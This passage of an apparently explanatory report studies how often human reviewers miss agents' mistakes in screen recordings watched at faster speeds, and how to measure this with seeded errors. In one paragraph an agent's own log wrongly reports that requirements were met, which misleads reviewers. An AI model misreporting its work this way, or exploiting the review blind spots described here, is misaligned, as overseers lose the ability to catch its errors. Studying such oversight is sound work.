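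People who noticed a defect also spent nearly twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, partly because repairing the code takes time. In the review of finished browser runs with the ordinary display, those who rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average and those who accepted one took 252, so extra time made little difference there. Neither study varied the available time, so hurrying may still make judgement worse.

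The two steps can be combined by multiplying the chance of seeing a mistake by the chance of recognising it. If reviewers recognise 54% of the mistakes they see, as in the browser study, the figures for mostly lasting events are:

| Share of mistakes caught | 1× | 8× |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 54% | 48% |
| Unfavourable case | 49% | 18% |

In the favourable case, going from normal speed to 8× lowers the share of mistakes caught by only six percentage points, because reviewers catch just 54% at normal speed. A company that slowed every review from 8× to 1× would pay for eight times as many hours and still miss 46% of mistakes. The 54% may be a little low, since some participants probably overlooked the relevant screenshot. If reviewers instead caught 86% at normal speed, the figure from the coding study, the share caught at 8× would fall to 75% in the favourable case.

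Tools that explain the agent's work don't reliably help reviewers recognise errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of each task, with a tick or a cross beside each requirement. Reviewers again rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers. They did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so the display showed a tick even when the log wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement.

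Seeing a failure seems to make people more alert to mistakes, but only briefly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a flawless task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds, a reviewer who watches 20 recordings in a row will be least alert to mistakes after a run of clean ones.

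## How can the loss be measured on one's own recordings?

A team that reviews agents' work can measure the loss by putting known mistakes into its own recordings, having people review them at different speeds, and counting what they miss. A small test gives only a rough answer, and reviewers probably do better in a test than at work.

### Building the test

The team should first list the events that would matter if missed, such as a payment to the wrong account, a deleted file or a warning that the agent dismissed. The list should include lasting changes, text and brief notices in roughly the proportions found in real runs, because the loss depends heavily on the kind of event.

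A team can seed an event, meaning place it in a recording on purpose, by changing the instruction the reviewer is given and leaving the footage as it is. If the agent ordered two tickets, the team tells the reviewer that the user had asked for three. The footage then has no traces of editing that could reveal the mistake. Dialogs and notices can't be seeded this way, but a script can open them on the agent's screen during the run.

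The test also needs runs without any events to measure the false alarm rate. Somebody has to check these runs carefully at normal speed, with the log, because agents make real mistakes too, and a reviewer who finds one has not raised a false alarm.

Suppose that each run lasts about 90 seconds, as GPT-6 Astra's desktop tasks did on average. Forty runs make an hour of footage. The team seeds one event in each of ten runs and leaves the other thirty clean. It prepares four such sets, A to D, and every reviewer watches each set once, at a different speed:

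| Reviewers | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1× | 2× | 8× | 4× |
| Group 2 | 2× | 4× | 1× | 8× |
| Group 3 | 4× | 8× | 2× | 1× |
| Group 4 | 8× | 1× | 4× | 2× |

Each reviewer sees a run at most once, so they can't remember where an event was. Every set appears at every speed, so a set with harder events doesn't make one speed look worse than the others.

The order of the speeds matters because people improve with practice. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. If everybody started at 1× and finished at 8×, practice could hide part of the loss. In the table, each speed appears once in each position and comes directly after each other speed once.

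With three reviewers in each group, the test gives 120 chances to find an event at each speed. Playback takes each reviewer just under two hours in total, not counting pauses.

For each run, reviewers say whether something went wrong and, if so, what and when. A report counts as a hit only if it describes the seeded event, so that lucky guesses don't count. Reports of problems in clean runs give the false alarm rate, which the team needs to calculate d′. Reviewers should be free to pause and rewind as they do at work, and the clock should run until they have written their last report. A reviewer who takes 24 minutes to review an hour of footage at the 4× setting has an effective speed-up of only 2.5×, and their miss rate should be reported against that figure.

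### How sure can a small test be?

Suppose a pilot test finds that reviewers caught 36 of 40 events at 1× and 28 of 40 at 4×. The hit rates are 90% and 70%, so the loss is 20 percentage points. The usual formula for the uncertainty of this difference is

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) = 0.087,

or 8.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 3 to 37 points. So the pilot suggests that 4× does some harm, but not whether the harm is trivial or enormous.

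More events narrow the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number:

| Events at each speed | 95% interval for a measured loss of 20 points |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3 to 37 points |
| 120 | 10 to 30 points |
| 460 | 15 to 25 points |

Smaller losses take many more events to detect. If the true hit rates are 90% and 80%, the team needs about 200 events at each speed to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. If they are 90% and 85%, the team needs about 680.

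Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat every event as a separate experiment. Events that the same person reviews are not independent. Somebody who is tired, or who doesn't know the software on the screen, may miss several events for the same reason. Suppose that four people produced the pilot's results, with ten events each at each speed:

| Reviewer | Found at 1× | Found at 4× | Loss |
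|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 0 points |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 10 points |
| Third | 9 | 7 | 20 points |
| Fourth | 9 | 4 | 50 points |

The average loss is still 20 points, but most of it comes from one person. Treating each reviewer's loss as one data point gives a standard deviation of 21.6 points and a standard error of half that, 10.8. With only four people, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side of the average, from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 54. The pilot therefore no longer shows that reviewers in general miss more at 4×. With twelve reviewers and the same pattern of losses, the interval would be about 8 to 32 points, so recruiting more reviewers is usually better than giving each one more events.

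Dissanayake and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared defects that came straight after a visible failure with defects that came one task later. Treating each task as separate gave a p-value of 0.023, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time if timing had no effect. When they compared participants instead, the p-value doubled to 0.046. They rely on the second figure because some participants contributed more than one task.

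Results vary between events as well as between people. In the same study, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Rotating the sets keeps this variation from distorting the comparison between speeds, but the test still provides little information about kinds of event that the team didn't seed.

Airports have long used seeding, with software that inserts images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. Ten events per speed are far too few to conclude that the fourth reviewer in the table is worse than the others.

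### Would two fast passes beat one slow one?

A reviewer who finds 70% of events at 4× could watch the recording twice in half the time it takes to watch it once at 1×. If the misses in the second pass were independent of those in the first, the reviewer would miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, and find 91%, slightly more than the 90% found at normal speed in the pilot.

A reviewer who watches a recording a second time tends to miss the same things. The player may skip the same frames again, a dialog box that appears briefly is just as hard to read, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a file name is wrong won't learn it by looking again. Only misses caused by bad luck, such as looking at the wrong corner of the screen when something happened, are likely to disappear.

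Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each picture twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). In one condition, people missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second. If the misses had been independent, 15% of the targets would have been missed both times, but the actual figure was 20%. The second look therefore found about half of the targets missed the first time.

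Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, give a formula for the share of targets that a person would miss every time. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares missed in each pass and P₁₂ is the share missed in both, it is

always missed = (P₁₂ − P₁ × P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

With the averages above, this gives about 12% of all targets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, misses of clearly visible letters were almost entirely random, but faint letters on a grainy background were much more likely to be missed twice.

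Applied to two passes at 4× with a 70% hit rate in each, the same model gives:

| Share of events always missed at 4× | Found after two passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% |

Two fast passes match the 90% hit rate of one slow pass only if the reviewer would miss no more than 2% of events on every pass at 4×. That might be true for lasting changes, but it almost certainly isn't for short-lived text, because the reviewer has too little time to read it on each pass. The letters in these experiments stayed visible until people answered, so the experiments don't include this cause of repeated misses.

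Medical studies have measured how much a second reading by a different person adds. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second radiologist raised the share of breast cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, the share would have reached 87%. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, the share rose from 87.8% to 94.8%, compared with 98.5% for independent misses. In the first programme the second reader found 13% of the cancers the first reader had missed, and in the other 57%. Some of the rest may have been impossible to see in the images, just as a reviewer cannot see an event that falls between two key frames.

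A team can get similar figures from its own test without extra testing. The three people in each group watch the same runs at the same speed, so the team can count how often two of them missed the same event and put the result into the formula to find what a second reviewer would add. Testing a second pass by the same person requires a separate set of runs.

A second pass should also help more if it differs from the first. The reviewer could look only at dialogs, or start the player at a slightly different moment to see different frames. Li and colleagues found that yellow boxes around all the letters on the screen reduced misses, mainly the repeated ones, although the search took longer. A dot that jumped to random places and a frame that moved across the picture didn't help. A second pass through a screen recording might similarly use boxes around everything that changed.

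### Why events found per hour is a poor guide

The number of events found per hour of work, which teams under time pressure may be tempted to measure, can rise even when reviewers miss more events. Suppose every hour of footage contains ten events. A perfect reviewer at 1× finds ten per hour of work. A reviewer at 8× who catches 30% finds three in 7.5 minutes, or 24 per hour of work, but misses seven of the ten events in each hour of footage.

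Counting events found per hour of review favors faster playback even when reviewers miss most of the events. At 8×, any hit rate above 12.5% scores higher than a perfect review at normal speed, and at 16× any hit rate above 6.25% does.

Events found per hour of review is a sensible measure when a team has far more footage than it can watch and wants to collect examples of mistakes. If there are eight hours of recordings and one hour to review them, a reviewer at 8× finds 24 of the 80 events, while one at 1× finds ten. The measure fails when someone relies on the review of each individual recording. Suppose one run in ten contains a single mistake. Out of 100 runs, a reviewer at 8× with a 30% hit rate and no false alarms stops three and passes 97, of which seven contain a mistake. This reduces the risk that a passed run is faulty only from 10% to 7.2%. A 90% hit rate would reduce it to 1.1%.

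The figures to report at each speed are the share of events missed, the false alarm rate and the total time per hour of footage. Readers can calculate events per hour from these, but events per hour alone doesn't show how many events were missed.

### A test full of events flatters the reviewer

In the test described here, one run in four contains an event. In real review work it may be one in a hundred, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

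*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed in the laboratory that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the pictures, 16% when they appeared in one picture in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. That paper also lists several replications.

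People also miss rare items more often outside simple laboratory searches. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

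Two experiments are closer to reviewing video. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had people watch up to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and report any that stayed faint for too long. The prevalence effect occurred here too, although "rare" meant a probability of 25%, the same share as in the test above. In simulated surveillance with several cameras, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours (FMLink, *Carnegie Mellon*, 2013).

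Searchers who rarely find anything may miss more targets because they give up sooner or become more reluctant to say yes. Their attention may also drift, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Feedback may matter too. In one experiment, 106 people who learned after every search whether they had been right missed more letters when the target was less common. A similar experiment with 98 people and no feedback found no reliable effect. Reviewers of agents' work seldom learn what they missed, so the effect might be weaker for them. But even the less common target in those experiments appeared in 20% of the pictures, so it was not very rare.

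Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared searches in which 4% of the pictures contained a target with searches in which extra seeded pictures raised the share to 44%. With the seeded pictures, people took longer to decide that no target was present, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 in the first of two experiments. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. If this holds for video, the d′ from a seeded test is a better guide to ordinary work than the hit rate. However, Chen and Howe note that other studies found a lower d′ when targets were rare.

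Making events as rare in the test as they are at work would solve the problem, but it would take many hours of reviewing. If one run in a hundred contained an event, 120 events would require 12,000 runs at each speed, or 300 hours of footage. Reviewing that footage would take 37.5 hours at 8× and 300 hours at 1×.

Hiding a few seeded runs in ordinary work over several months takes less effort. The study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* did this with 14 radiologists in a breast screening practice. The added cases raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case had been added. They missed more cancers than six of them did in a separate session where cancers were common. In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) wanted a similar test for camera operators during normal shifts, because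 people in earlier tests knew they were being tested and probably concentrated harder.

The team could then run the large test once to compare speeds, and use the hidden runs to check the hit rate at the speed it has chosen. If reviewers find 70% of events in the test but only 50% in the hidden runs, the test has overstated their performance by 20 percentage points. The team has to tell reviewers beforehand that some runs will contain seeded mistakes, without saying which, and remove those runs before anyone acts on the reports.

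Frequent seeding can also skew what reviewers catch. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that seeded targets with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target they had seeded. If a team always plants wrong totals, its reviewers may get good at catching wrong totals, and their hit rate may be a poor estimate of how often they notice permission dialogs.

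The prevalence effect could also change the comparison between speeds. At work, a reviewer at 1× may watch for hours without finding anything, so their mind has more time to wander than at 4×. Accuracy might then fall more at 1× than at 4×, and a 20-point gap in the test could be smaller in practice. The gap could also be larger if reviewers at 4× are quicker to dismiss a half-seen flicker. Hidden runs at both speeds would show which is true, but with events this rare, collecting enough data would take months.
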